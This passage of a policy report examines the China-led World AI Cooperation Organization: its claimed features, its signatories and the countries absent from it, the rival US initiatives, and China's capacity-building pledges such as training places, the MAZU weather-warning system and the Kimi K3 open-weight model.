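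Xu had no draft charter to work from and cites no document or official for any of these features. CGTN labels the piece as the author's opinion. The official summaries of the Agreement a year later do not confirm any of the features.

Company votes are hard to reconcile with what officials have said since. They call WAICO intergovernmental, and Xinhua lists sovereign equality among the principles its members will follow. Companies could still have votes, since employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments in the International Labour Organization, which is also intergovernmental. But Chinese officials have never mentioned such an unusual arrangement, even though it would have been a selling point for an organization that critics expect Beijing to dominate.

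It is harder to judge whether the Agreement creates tiers of membership. Its membership provisions could distinguish full members from observers or associates, as many treaties do, but the only category officials have named is "founding member", and they haven't attached any extra rights to it. Xu's idea was different, since it would have rewarded countries for committing to shared standards. No official source describes a system like that.

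The compensation fund is the least plausible of the claims. A royalty on AI revenues would work like an international tax. Members would have to pass laws to collect it, and their largest AI companies, many of them Chinese, would have to pay it. Russia could hardly have accepted such a scheme by government decree, and the royalty would fit poorly with the promise of no unnecessary restrictions. WAICO may well have a fund, but voluntary contributions would normally finance it.

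Xu got the general direction right. Xu put capacity building at the center of WAICO's mission and expected the organization to align with the Global Digital Compact, and both points appear in Xinhua's account a year later. Xu's details about votes, tiers and royalties are best treated as proposals or guesses.

### What Indonesia still has to do

Indonesia's signature in July left most of the legal work undone, assuming the treaty requires later approval, as the Chinese and Russian steps suggest.

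Indonesia first has to choose how to approve the agreement. Under its 2000 law on international agreements, parliament must pass an act to approve treaties that create new legal norms or cover subjects such as defense, territory, human rights or foreign loans. The president can approve others by regulation and send parliament a copy. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the list was not exhaustive, and that parliament must also approve treaties with broad and fundamental effects on people's lives that burden the state's finances or require new legislation. The president would probably approve a cooperation agreement with voluntary funding by regulation. Large compulsory dues would give parliament a reason to ask for a vote.

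The foreign ministry would then deliver Indonesia's formal consent to whoever keeps the treaty's records. That is very likely the Chinese government, since Russia's decree orders the Russian foreign ministry to notify Beijing. Russia took four months from signature to decree, but Indonesia could take much longer without breaking any promise.

Until then, Indonesia's only duty as a signatory is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. This rule appears in the Vienna Convention, which Indonesia never joined, but most governments and lawyers accept it as customary law. It would be difficult to violate, since Indonesia could skip meetings, criticize WAICO or sign an AI agreement with the United States without breaching it.

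The Agreement would bind Indonesia under international law once it was in force and Indonesia had ratified it. Indonesia would have to follow any provisions on dues, immunities and decisions, and it would have a seat and presumably a vote. If an Indonesian company then trained a language model on American chips and sold it to hospitals in Jakarta, nothing in the official summaries would require the company to register the model with WAICO, test it to a Chinese standard or share its weights. Indonesian law would still govern the product.

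If WAICO adopted a common format for describing medical datasets, Indonesia's standards agency could copy it, adapt it or ignore it, unless the Agreement makes such decisions binding. Pressure to adopt the format would more likely come from financial incentives. If a WAICO project offered Indonesian hospitals free software that used the format, they would have a good practical reason to use it even if no treaty required them to.

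Members could find it difficult to leave if the agreement has no withdrawal clause. Most founding treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, often six months or a year. Without such a clause, the Vienna Convention by default allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. Indonesia's negotiators presumably know which case applies, and they would also want to know whether a departing member still owes its unpaid dues.

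## Which countries have joined, and which have stayed out?

WAICO has 37 identifiable signatories, most of them in Asia and Africa. China counts one more, which its officials did not name when they announced the total. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa have signed. No EU country is among the identified signatories, nor are the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan or India.

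### The list of signatories

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* has the fullest list. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese technical standards for European standards bodies. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), an English version of a Chinese notice, gives the dates of the later signatures.

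| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam (31 July) | 15 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo (31 July) | 13 |
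| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica (30 July) | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia (31 July) | 4 |
| Unidentified | None | One country, by 3 November | 1 |
| All | 29 | 9 | 38 |

SESEC counts Russia as Asian. It appears under Europe here because most Russians live there.

Eight countries are known to have signed late. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July. The next day, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting with Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, and the ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania signed separately. An account that covers only Liu's meeting therefore lists five new members instead of eight.

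Dominica is easy to confuse with the Dominican Republic, a much larger country. Fudan's English text calls Martin Charles the "Dominican Ambassador", which could refer to either country, but then says he signed for the government of Dominica. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV also used the Chinese name for Dominica.

One signature is still unaccounted for. The simplest explanation is that another government signed between August and early November without much publicity. Thailand's prime minister heard Xi's speech in Shanghai, but that is weak evidence that Thailand signed, because many governments sent people to the conference without signing anything.

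### Where the sources disagree

The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne accounts for only 28 of the original 29 signatories, leaving out Nicaragua. SESEC's list shows that the report's twelve Asian countries include China.

Of the 29 original members, 26 are countries of the Global South, if China counts as one. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London research institute Chatham House, describes all 29 that way and gives Russia as an example. Few definitions of the term would include Russia, and the other two exceptions, Serbia and Belarus, are European countries. The commentary also names Malaysia, South Africa and Senegal as members, which Reuters did not, and all three appear on SESEC's list.

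Nineteen of the original 29 countries appear in at least one account besides SESEC's. China's foreign ministry named the people who signed for five foreign governments. RCC, the post-Soviet communications group, lists Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays a Caixin report, adds Ethiopia and Cameroon.

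There is less evidence for the other ten: Algeria, Cambodia, the Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman and Zambia. SESEC's regional totals match those from Reuters, so it probably hasn't missed a country or added one, though it could still have a name wrong. Zambia's inclusion is unsurprising because it has co-led China's capacity-building group at the UN with Beijing.

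Mozambique's membership is slightly less certain. Mozambique belongs to Forum Macao, a body that links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, but the body's headline, *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), names only Brazil and China. An editor may just have chosen the biggest names.

### What the members have in common

Membership closely follows that of groups in which China already has influence. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group led by China and Russia, had ten member states at its 2025 summit, and all except India are on SESEC's list. Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed, while the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste have not. Participation is lower in Africa, where 13 of more than fifty countries have signed, and Nigeria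 and Egypt are not among them.

SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Ordinary population figures give a lower share of people, about 40 percent, or 3.3 billion, of whom 1.4 billion live in China. SESEC adds that most members have limited technical capabilities. China is the only member that builds AI models close to the best in the world, so it is the main potential supplier as well as the host.

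A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that China plans to expand the organization's membership "vastly", mostly by adding countries from the Global South. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the open invitation that the foreign ministry repeated in November.

### Why members say they joined

Kazakhstan wants influence over international rules. President Tokayev said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev has talked of competing to write the rules, and the country has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. A country of 20 million people would struggle to influence talks between Washington and Beijing, but it could have considerable influence in a new organization, particularly if it hosts one of the offices.

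Ethiopia's explanation is much more general. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) quotes the Ministry of Innovation and Technology as saying that membership reflects a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation". The ministry also praised WAICO's aims in almost the same words as the Agreement. Xinhua's account mentions no project, training place or data center that Ethiopia expects in return. Practical help was presumably part of the attraction, since Belete Molla, the minister responsible for technology, signed the Agreement himself.

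RCC makes a regional version of Kazakhstan's argument, calling WAICO a step towards "balanced rules of the game" that would take account of countries still building their digital capacity. Six of WAICO's members belong to RCC, but this is RCC's view and not a statement by any one of their governments.

China had already been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through AI capacity building, an Asian diplomat told Reuters, according to The Next Web. The diplomat also said that China "portrays itself" as speaking for developing countries that are falling behind. The diplomat was describing China's message without quite endorsing it, and several of the region's governments may see it the same way.

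Some members have added WAICO to their existing Western ties. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and Serbia hosted its 2024 summit in Belgrade. SESEC describes WAICO as the Partnership's counterpart for developing countries. Brazil and Indonesia belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, but both are also candidates to join the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Serbia and Georgia are candidates for EU membership, which would require them to adopt the EU's AI Act. Nothing in the official summaries of WAICO would prevent that.

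Pakistan had less reason to hesitate about joining, because China supplies most of its imported weapons and is one of its largest creditors, and the invitation carried few known obligations.

Joining was even easier for Russia, Iran and Cuba. American sanctions and export controls already bar them from legally buying advanced American chips and using most American AI services, so they had little American technology to lose. Indonesia and Kazakhstan, by contrast, do business with both China and the United States and had to consider how Washington might react.

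### The countries outside

A country missing from the list hasn't necessarily refused to join. SESEC, which seems to have seen the treaty, reports that any state can become a member. It also describes two organs that the Chinese summaries leave out, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. A cautious government could therefore wait for the treaty to enter into force, or seek observer status without taking on a member's duties.

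The United States is the least likely country to join. In June 2026, some weeks before the signing, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had complained that international efforts on AI promoted burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies had tried to influence those efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

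Neither statement was about WAICO. The Action Plan came out days before Li Qiang proposed the organization, and Helberg was speaking about global bodies in general. He also said that American officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure, but had not yet decided. Washington therefore objects mainly to international bodies that make rules, while China says that WAICO will mostly provide practical help. But WAICO's Shanghai headquarters and possible role in technical standards would worry the administration for other reasons.

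Most of the other prominent absentees have joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the group's declaration at its launch in December 2025, and the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026.

These governments have given different reasons for taking part, or have different relationships with Washington:

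- Japan presents Pax Silica as a matter of economic security. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026), it describes cooperation among "like-minded countries" to strengthen supply chains.
- India joined on 20 February 2026 and signed a separate AI statement with the United States the same day, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. India belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, so it is used to sitting in groups with China.
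- The European Union takes part too, although it disagrees with Washington about regulation. In April, Helberg told an audience in Brussels that Europe's rules were driving American companies away. If WAICO's treaty admits only states as members, the EU itself could at most become an observer, but its 27 countries could join individually.

The Gulf monarchies have split. Oman signed the WAICO Agreement in July, three weeks after the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Bahrain signed a US-led statement on AI in Washington. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presents the UAE's signing as support for a "trusted and inclusive" AI system with secure supply chains. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait are not on SESEC's list.

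In November a smaller group of ten countries went further, signing a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the technology and infrastructure needed to develop AI, Sputnik reports. The signatories were the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel, India, Qatar, the UAE, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The declaration covers software, materials and know-how as well as ports, communications and power supplies. The State Department also described plans for joint working groups on AI applications, supply chains and security. None of the ten countries is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

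Joining Pax Silica does not rule out joining WAICO, since Kazakhstan belongs to both, though it appears to be the only country that does. About 130 of the UN's 193 members have signed neither the WAICO Agreement nor the Pax Silica declaration. They include Mexico, Nigeria, Egypt and Turkey, unless one of these four is the unnamed 38th member that China counts in WAICO.

### The American offer

The United States also wants to sell AI to developing countries and help them use it. It does this mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which promotes a "stack" of chips, data centers, models and software that are meant to work together. The White House promoted the program at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combines the offer with a "rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI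 sovereignty". On this view, a country becomes sovereign by running good technology at home, and international rules hinder this.

LatestLY, an Indian news site, describes several parts of the program. Under the National Champions Initiative, the US Commerce Department will include leading AI companies from partner countries in the American packages. This addresses the worry that buying a complete foreign system would leave local companies with nothing to do. A new Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, will send technical experts to help governments use AI in public services. The Treasury plans a fund at the World Bank for countries that can't easily afford AI, alongside loans and other support from American agencies such as the Export-Import Bank.

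The World Bank fund shows that Washington will work through an international organization when it wants to finance exports. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that US officials have also used bilateral agreements to strengthen American companies' position abroad. Much of the US program, like many of China's promises, consists of announcements, so a government would need to know what it would actually receive and at what price.

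The closest American equivalent to a membership document is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the three Gulf states signed and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, private investment and wider access to computing power, and say they will "explore opportunities" to export their AI stack together. The statement uses weak verbs throughout ("aim", "seek", "plan") and doesn't set up an organization, budget or voting system. It supports both open and closed models and doesn't forbid signatories from joining other groups.

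ITIF counts 35 signatories, separate from the 25 behind the Pax Silica declaration. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* confuses the two and gives Pax Silica 35 members. The difference matters when comparing the initiative with WAICO, because agreeing to a short statement of shared hopes is easier than approving a treaty.

### What a government has to weigh

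China's open-weight models are probably its most attractive product for a country with little AI industry of its own. Chatham House points out that users can adapt Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and run it much more cheaply than the leading American models. But a government can download it without joining WAICO, so membership would be worth more if it brought the engineers, computing power and money needed to use such a model. Even compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than many AI servers can hold in memory, so a ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane could download the model for free and still be unable to run it.

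It would also need chips, and many of the best are American. The US government has repeatedly changed its rules on who may buy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries and restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, two days before companies had to start complying. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models before release, according to Nextgov. Participation is voluntary and the order concerns security, but it still gives foreign customers another US policy to watch.

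Some governments have responded by offering the United States more control. According to Middle East AI News, the UAE proposed a system for Pax Silica that would verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. A rich country that wants tens of thousands of chips may accept these checks in return for a steady supply, while a poorer one that wants a few hundred might prefer a supplier that imposes fewer.

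China could become less dependable too. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights. Under a ban, foreign users could keep the copies they already have but would miss later versions, and older models fall behind quickly. A country that joined WAICO mainly for open models would then depend on Beijing's export policy, much as buyers of American chips depend on Washington's.

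Dealing with both sides is therefore sensible insurance, and Kazakhstan has gone furthest. Madiyev, who signed the WAICO Agreement in Shanghai, also signed the AI Opportunity statement in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. His government highlighted computing power, chips, private investment and critical minerals. Kazakhstan can offer minerals and energy in return, so both powers have a reason to tolerate its ties to the other. Lesotho or Togo would have much less to bargain with if the State Department sent its draft letter warning partners against rival frameworks.

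## What does the organization offer developing countries?

WAICO has no known program of its own that a developing country could apply to. Instead, China's government has promised training places, cooperation centers and a weather-warning system, and Chinese companies offer open-weight models that anyone can download, whether or not their country has joined WAICO. The government's promises address a real need, but they don't include computing power, the most expensive part of that need.

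### The gap between countries

Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI, and that American and Chinese companies operated most of them. China has 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, according to figures that Xinhua reported from a government press conference on 26 August 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If officials counted in half-precision arithmetic, as is usual in China, that is the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

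Model-building is just as concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable new models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China, three from Europe and very few from anywhere else. Skills are harder to measure, because surveys of "AI talent" can include both people who use a chatbot at work and people who could train one.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) treats connectivity, computing power, local context (such as training data) and skills as the foundations a country needs. These depend on one another because engineers tend to leave if they have no chips to work with, and chips are of little use without engineers. Fudan University researchers similarly argue that rich countries should move from transferring technology to building capacity jointly. They list needs including local computing, data governance, tools for assessing safety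 and models for languages with little digital text.

In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General warned that without deliberate help, many countries could end up only consuming AI that others design, or supplying resources for it. Governments seem to agree. At a Beijing workshop in September 2026, officials from developing countries asked for talent, infrastructure, models and governance expertise, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). They were speaking as guests in Beijing, so better evidence comes from the more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. In those submissions, governments gave priority to capacity building while most other groups put safety first, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) for the Asia Society, an American nonprofit.

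### Xi's three pledges

Xi made his three pledges on 17 July 2026, just after telling the Shanghai conference that WAICO had come into being. Each pledge runs for five years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026).

| Pledge | Who would run it | Who would pay | Whose promise it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 places in training and seminar programs for developing countries | Not stated; Chinese ministries and universities ran earlier courses | China, by implication; no budget given | China's |
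| AI application cooperation centers with six regional groupings | Not stated | Not stated | China's, with each grouping as partner |
| Use of the MAZU weather-warning system by 30 countries | Not stated; presumably China's weather service and its foreign counterparts | Not stated | China's |

Xi made each of these pledges on China's behalf and gave WAICO no part in them, so they belong to China's foreign aid, at least for now. Alex He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, a commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI, nevertheless counts the training places and the centers among WAICO's near-term priorities and expects China to fund much of the organization's work. He may well be right that the pledges will end up with WAICO. If they do, the same 5,000 places could appear in both China's aid record and WAICO's, and anyone adding up the help on offer would need to avoid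 counting them twice.

The six groupings are BRICS, ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the main regional bodies of Africa, the Arab world, and Latin America and the Caribbean. At least two of the centers are not new ideas. Xi told the BRICS summit in Kazan in October 2024 that China had launched an AI center with that group. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026), an October 2026 report for the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the director of a center for China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's countries. The foreign ministry's English text uses the verb "develop" for China's role in the centers, which could mean founding new ones or enlarging those it has.

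The MAZU pledge is also vague. The ministry says China will "enable" 30 countries to use the system. Fortune (2026) describes this as access, while China Economic Review, relaying Caixin, describes it as promoting deployment. Giving a country a login to a Chinese forecasting website might satisfy the weakest reading, whereas adapting the system to the country's rivers and connecting it to local sensors would take years of joint work.

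None of the three pledges includes chips or computing time. The closest official text is an action plan that China's NDRC and other Chinese departments, rather than WAICO, issued the same day. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas, including data, talent, standards and ethics, and says the plan calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services". The article gives no quantity, price or list of recipients.

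### A thousand places a year

The pledge of 5,000 places over five years covers developing countries in general. If they were shared equally among the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight places a year. If only the 28 countries that signed alongside China in July received them, each would get about 36 a year. By November, China counted 38 founding members, up from 29, and sharing the places among the other 37 would give each about 27 a year.

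The AI training pledge is also small by the standards of Chinese aid. China's 2021 white paper on foreign aid reported training about 200,000 people from 2013 to 2018, or some 33,000 a year across all subjects, from farming to public administration. The pledge would add about 3 percent to that yearly figure, or less if some of its places replace seats on other courses.

That doesn't make the places worthless. In a government with very few AI specialists, eight well-chosen officials a year could change how a ministry buys software or writes its data rules. A lot depends on who goes and what they study. Xi's phrase was "training and seminar programs", which suggests short courses, and recent Chinese courses give an idea of the likely format:

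- China Daily (2025) reported 37 representatives of 35 developing countries at a six-day workshop in Beijing in May 2025. The foreign ministry hosted it and Tsinghua University organized it.
- The next workshop, at East China Normal University in October 2025, brought together officials and experts from 20 countries, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025).
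- In April 2026, 21 people from 12 developing countries took a two-week course in Shanghai hosted by the science ministry, according to Fudan University's CGAIG's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026).
- The same month, nearly 40 people from 16 countries and regions, including mainland China and Hong Kong, joined an AI and cybersecurity program run by the World Internet Conference (2026), a China-based organization for internet policy.
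- Harbin Institute of Technology trained about 20 people from eight countries, Russia among them, for 15 days in Shenzhen. They worked in groups on industrial uses of AI in their own countries.

To reach 1,000 places a year, China would need 25 to 50 such courses of 20 to 40 people each. The five listed here provided roughly 140 places in about a year. The list is certainly incomplete, since an article published by the World Internet Conference mentions further courses in 2026 for ASEAN, Central Asian and Arab countries. The pledge would therefore probably increase AI training, as long as China doesn't meet it by relabeling general courses that include a lecture on AI.

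A two-week course in Shanghai can teach an official what to ask a supplier, but it can't train an engineer to keep a model running. People who do gain those engineering skills may soon get better offers abroad. In 2031, the number of participants still doing related work in their home countries would be a more useful measure than the number of places filled, which will be easy to report.

### What China reported in October

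During a forum held on 23–25 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, China published a progress report on the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan it presented at the UN in 2024. According to China News Service, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the next day that the report reviews two years of results, lessons and examples, and that it treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal.

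Guo gave no total for people trained, countries helped or money spent. Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), an English account of the same answer, has no such figures either. Any count therefore has to rely on separate announcements. The October 2025 workshop clearly counts, because the foreign ministry described it as a step in carrying out the plan. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented the plan, he offered ten training and seminar programs by the end of 2025, and the progress report can be checked against that number.

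Projects outside the classroom are harder to assess. A China Daily (2026) article by a Fudan researcher mentions a multilingual AI translation center for ASEAN and 5,300 hectares of precision farming in Mozambique's Gaza Province that uses drones and BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The area covered doesn't show whether farmers harvested more rice or kept more money after paying for the equipment, and guiding a drone by satellite may involve little of what most people now call AI.

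Guo also said that every country has a right to "foundational capabilities for independent AI development", in Xinhua's translation. Short courses and access to a weather system fall well short of that standard. To meet it, a country would need enough computing power, data and staff to build or substantially change a model itself, and China has not pledged anything so far that would supply all three.

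### MAZU in Pakistan

MAZU, named after a Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors, uses AI to improve forecasts and early warnings of floods, typhoons, heatwaves and other extreme weather. The China Meteorological Administration, the country's weather service, introduced the system at the Shanghai conference in 2025.

Pakistan, where floods killed more than 1,700 people in 2022, is a good place to try it. Global Times' *Foreign officials, CEOs see AI opportunities with China at WAIC* (2026) reports that Chinese and Pakistani weather authorities began developing a local version in 2023, adapted to monsoon rain, heavy precipitation and glacial lake outbursts, in which water breaks through the ice or rubble holding back a mountain lake. This work began two years before Li Qiang proposed WAICO.

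A flood warning saves lives only if every step behind it works. Satellites and rain gauges have to supply current data, a model has to predict the rain, and hydrologists have to work out which rivers will overflow. Then someone has to warn the people downstream early enough for them to leave, and they have to believe the warning.

AI has clearly helped forecast the weather. In 2023, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast matched or beat the leading conventional global forecast on many measures. Once trained, they needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power, so a weather service without a supercomputer could benefit a lot. Floods from glacial lakes are harder to predict because a natural dam can fail on a dry day. A warning may then depend on a sensor at the lake and a working phone signal in the valley.

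Global Times gives no results for the Pakistani version, such as warning times, missed floods or false alarms, and doesn't make clear whether Pakistan's forecasters use the system. Bilal Bin Saqib, a Pakistani minister of state who visited the 2026 conference, praised MAZU but said "it would be great for us to have access" to such analysis. The remark is odd because Pakistan had spent three years helping to develop the system. However, Saqib also heads Pakistan's regulator for virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, so he may not have known what the weather service was using.

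An independent evaluation would need to compare MAZU's warnings over at least one monsoon season with the forecasts Pakistan already had and with what actually happened. A fall in deaths wouldn't be enough to show that MAZU works, because the UN Development Programme has run a project on glacial lake floods in northern Pakistan, with money from the Green Climate Fund, that could also have saved lives. Without this comparison, there is evidence that two weather services are cooperating, but not that anyone gets a better warning.

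### What a country can do with Kimi K3

Open-weight models may help developing countries sooner than any of the pledges, and they require no treaty. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), another Global Times article, calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model.

K3 is an open-weight model, so a country's engineers can run it on local machines without paying Moonshot for each answer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, such as court judgments or questions from farmers in a local language.

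The hardware is the first obstacle. Even in compressed form, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, while a standard server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory. A ministry would therefore need at least two servers to run it. Together they would probably cost more than half a million dollars and draw around 20 kilowatts before cooling. Most governments could afford this, but two servers would serve only one ministry or a few hospitals. The servers would also need steady electricity. Zambia, for example, had power cuts lasting most of the day during the 2024 drought.

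Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has made a similar point about his company's models. According to Alex He's summary of Liang's recent comments, releasing the weights doesn't remove the barriers to using them, because a large model is difficult to deploy well and even harder to run cheaply. Liang had a reason to stress the difficulty, since he was explaining why openness doesn't hurt DeepSeek's business, but the memory and power requirements support his point.

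A country also needs people to maintain the servers, prepare the training examples, and test the model before a hospital relies on it. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, notes in the think tank's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to talk into breaking their safety rules than comparable Western ones. A country that runs such a model itself is also responsible for catching these failures.

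Local data can be scarcer than chips. Downloaded weights don't come with the text used to train them, and a model trained on little Lao or Bemba will handle those languages poorly until someone collects and checks more text in them. Governments own useful material, such as parliamentary records and school textbooks, but much of it exists only on paper.

A much smaller model makes more sense for many purposes. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a single good graphics card when compressed, and it may be adequate for translating forms or sorting complaints. K3 attracts attention because it comes close to the best American systems, but a ministry starting out would probably learn more from a small model that its own staff could run and repair.

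### Will China keep the weights open?

In July 2026, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. The authorities had already discussed foreign access with technology companies, including access to unreleased models. But when Graylin and colleagues visited Shanghai that month, heads of Chinese labs said the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing their model weights. The lab heads described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice.

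Graylin offers three explanations: officials hadn't yet told the labs, the government was divided, or the planned limits were narrower than a general ban. The last seems most likely, since it fits both accounts. A rule aimed at a few future models would give the labs little reason to complain about the ones they had already released.

Xi's own position would allow such a rule. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China reads his July speech as a renewed commitment to open source. According to the foreign ministry's summary, Xi said countries should "encourage open source", but Alex He points out that neither the speech nor WAICO's founding announcement explicitly commits China to open models.

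Schaefer also says Chinese companies may stop releasing their best work because rising training costs make it tempting to charge for access, and because more powerful models are riskier to release to everyone. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes in the same forum that it is unclear whether Beijing's interest in controls comes from fear of unsafe AI or of losing its technology to rivals. If Beijing fears losing its technology, the pressure to restrict releases would probably grow as Chinese models improve.

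Official statements since July have still favored openness. At the August press conference, officials said that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, and the industry ministry planned to support more open-source projects. Guo described openness as one of the October progress report's principles. *坚持AI自主可控与开放合作并举* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argued on 30 October that China needs to control its own high-end chips and basic software, but that working in isolation won't produce models that stay ahead.

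A complete ban therefore looks unlikely for now, but all of these statements are compatible with holding back the strongest models. A government that plans to build public services on Chinese weights should keep its own copies and the software needed to run them, and avoid designs that work with only one company's model.

### Is WAICO a new source of help?

Blablová judges that WAICO, on present evidence, is mostly "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". The record supports most of this judgment. China was running the training courses, working with Pakistan's weather service and setting up regional AI centers before anyone signed the Agreement. Chinese ministries and universities hosted the courses, and in July Xi promised more of the same in China's name.

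"Bilaterally" is less accurate, because the 2025 workshop in Beijing drew people from 35 countries and the centers connect China with whole regional blocs. China organizes all of these activities and decides on their size. WAICO would then be one more label for Chinese programs, after the Action Plan, the Group of Friends at the UN and the "AI+" cooperation initiative.

Blablová also wrote in early August, less than three weeks after the signing. WAICO still wasn't operating in November, so it could hardly have had projects of its own when she wrote. Her description fits what WAICO inherited, but it doesn't show what the organization will do once it has a staff and a budget. She leaves open whether concrete projects will follow.

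A working multilateral body could handle some projects better than separate deals with Beijing, such as adapting AI models to shared languages. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brunei use closely related forms of Malay, Kenya and Tanzania share Swahili, and Brazil and Mozambique share Portuguese. All seven have signed the Agreement. Countries that share a language could pool text and recordings, pay once to adapt a model, and each keep a copy. Brazil could supply most of the expertise for Portuguese, so not all the help would have to come from China.

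Computing power could work the same way. Several countries could share two servers that one ministry leaves idle every night if they agreed on who gets which hours, whose law protects the data and who pays for repairs. A permanent secretariat is useful because it can settle these questions once instead of in dozens of separate contracts.

Members could also use WAICO to ask China for more openness about its projects. A small country has little power on its own to demand that China publish the cost of a training course or let outsiders test MAZU, but thirty countries on a governing council could require both before a project carries the organization's name. They might also ask for continued access to Chinese model weights if Beijing restricts exports, though no Chinese official is known to have offered this. Their power to insist would depend on the voting rules, which have not been published,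 and on how much of the budget China provides.

Graylin listed WAICO's first substantive work program among the things to watch in the 90 days after the Asia Society's report. A program with a published budget and at least one project that China neither runs nor funds would be the clearest sign that Blablová's description no longer fits the organization.

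## What could it do about AI safety, standards and rights?

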